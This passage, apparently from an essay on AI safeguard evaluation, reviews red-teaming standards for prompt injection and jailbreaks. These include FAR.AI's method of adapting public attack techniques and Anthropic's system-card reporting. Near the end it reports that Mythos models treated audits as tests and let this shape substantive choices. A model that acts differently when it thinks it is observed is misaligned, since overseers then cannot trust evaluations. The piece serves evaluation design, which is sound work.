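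Anthropic's November advice is mostly about the quality of each measurement. Ryan summarises its three priorities as defining the target before testing, validating automated graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that minor design choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended, can shift results, which is consistent with Epifantsev and colleagues' experiments. But a developer could follow all three priorities with a single carrier and get a precise measurement of only a small part of the product.

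FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is much closer to a plan for combinations. It names the harms, supplies the techniques and describes how to combine them systematically. The goal is that no known or easily discoverable version of these techniques can reliably obtain operational help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues adapt public techniques instead of copying them, because providers tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. A developer therefore can't meet the standard just by blocking well-known wordings. Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't make a model secure, but that failing shows its safeguards are behind the state of the art, which is sensible for a minimum standard. The tests so far cover only chat, so a developer of agents would have to add carriers such as email and stored memory.

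Official guidance is more general. UK AISI's process can accommodate a grid but starts from the developer's own requirements, so weak requirements could produce an easy test. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests red-teaming and lists prompt injection among the threats to test, but doesn't specify which combinations to run. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to state-of-the-art evaluations in the modalities relevant to each systemic risk, and to mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. These commitments come close to requiring developers to vary the medium, but let them choose the entry points and strategies.

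Outsiders would look for results by cell in system cards, some of which contain part of this information. Anthropic's late-2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported prompt-injection results separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. These are settings more than carriers, but a reader can at least see whether an agent is weaker in one than in another.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 groups its safety results by subject, including user wellbeing and bias. It reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on which carriers and strategies the testers tried and for how long. The summary also acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests, which readers also need to know to interpret a low failure rate.

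The two models are unusually well suited to a matched comparison because they are the same model with different safeguards. If Anthropic ran identical cells on both and published the results side by side, readers could see which attacks the model resists by itself and which only the stricter safeguards stop.

Published cells would also need a note on whether the model recognised the test. In automated audits of the later Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from Anthropic's own card and objects that the card gives almost no information about how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A breakdown by carrier would also help, since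 awareness may vary from cell to cell.
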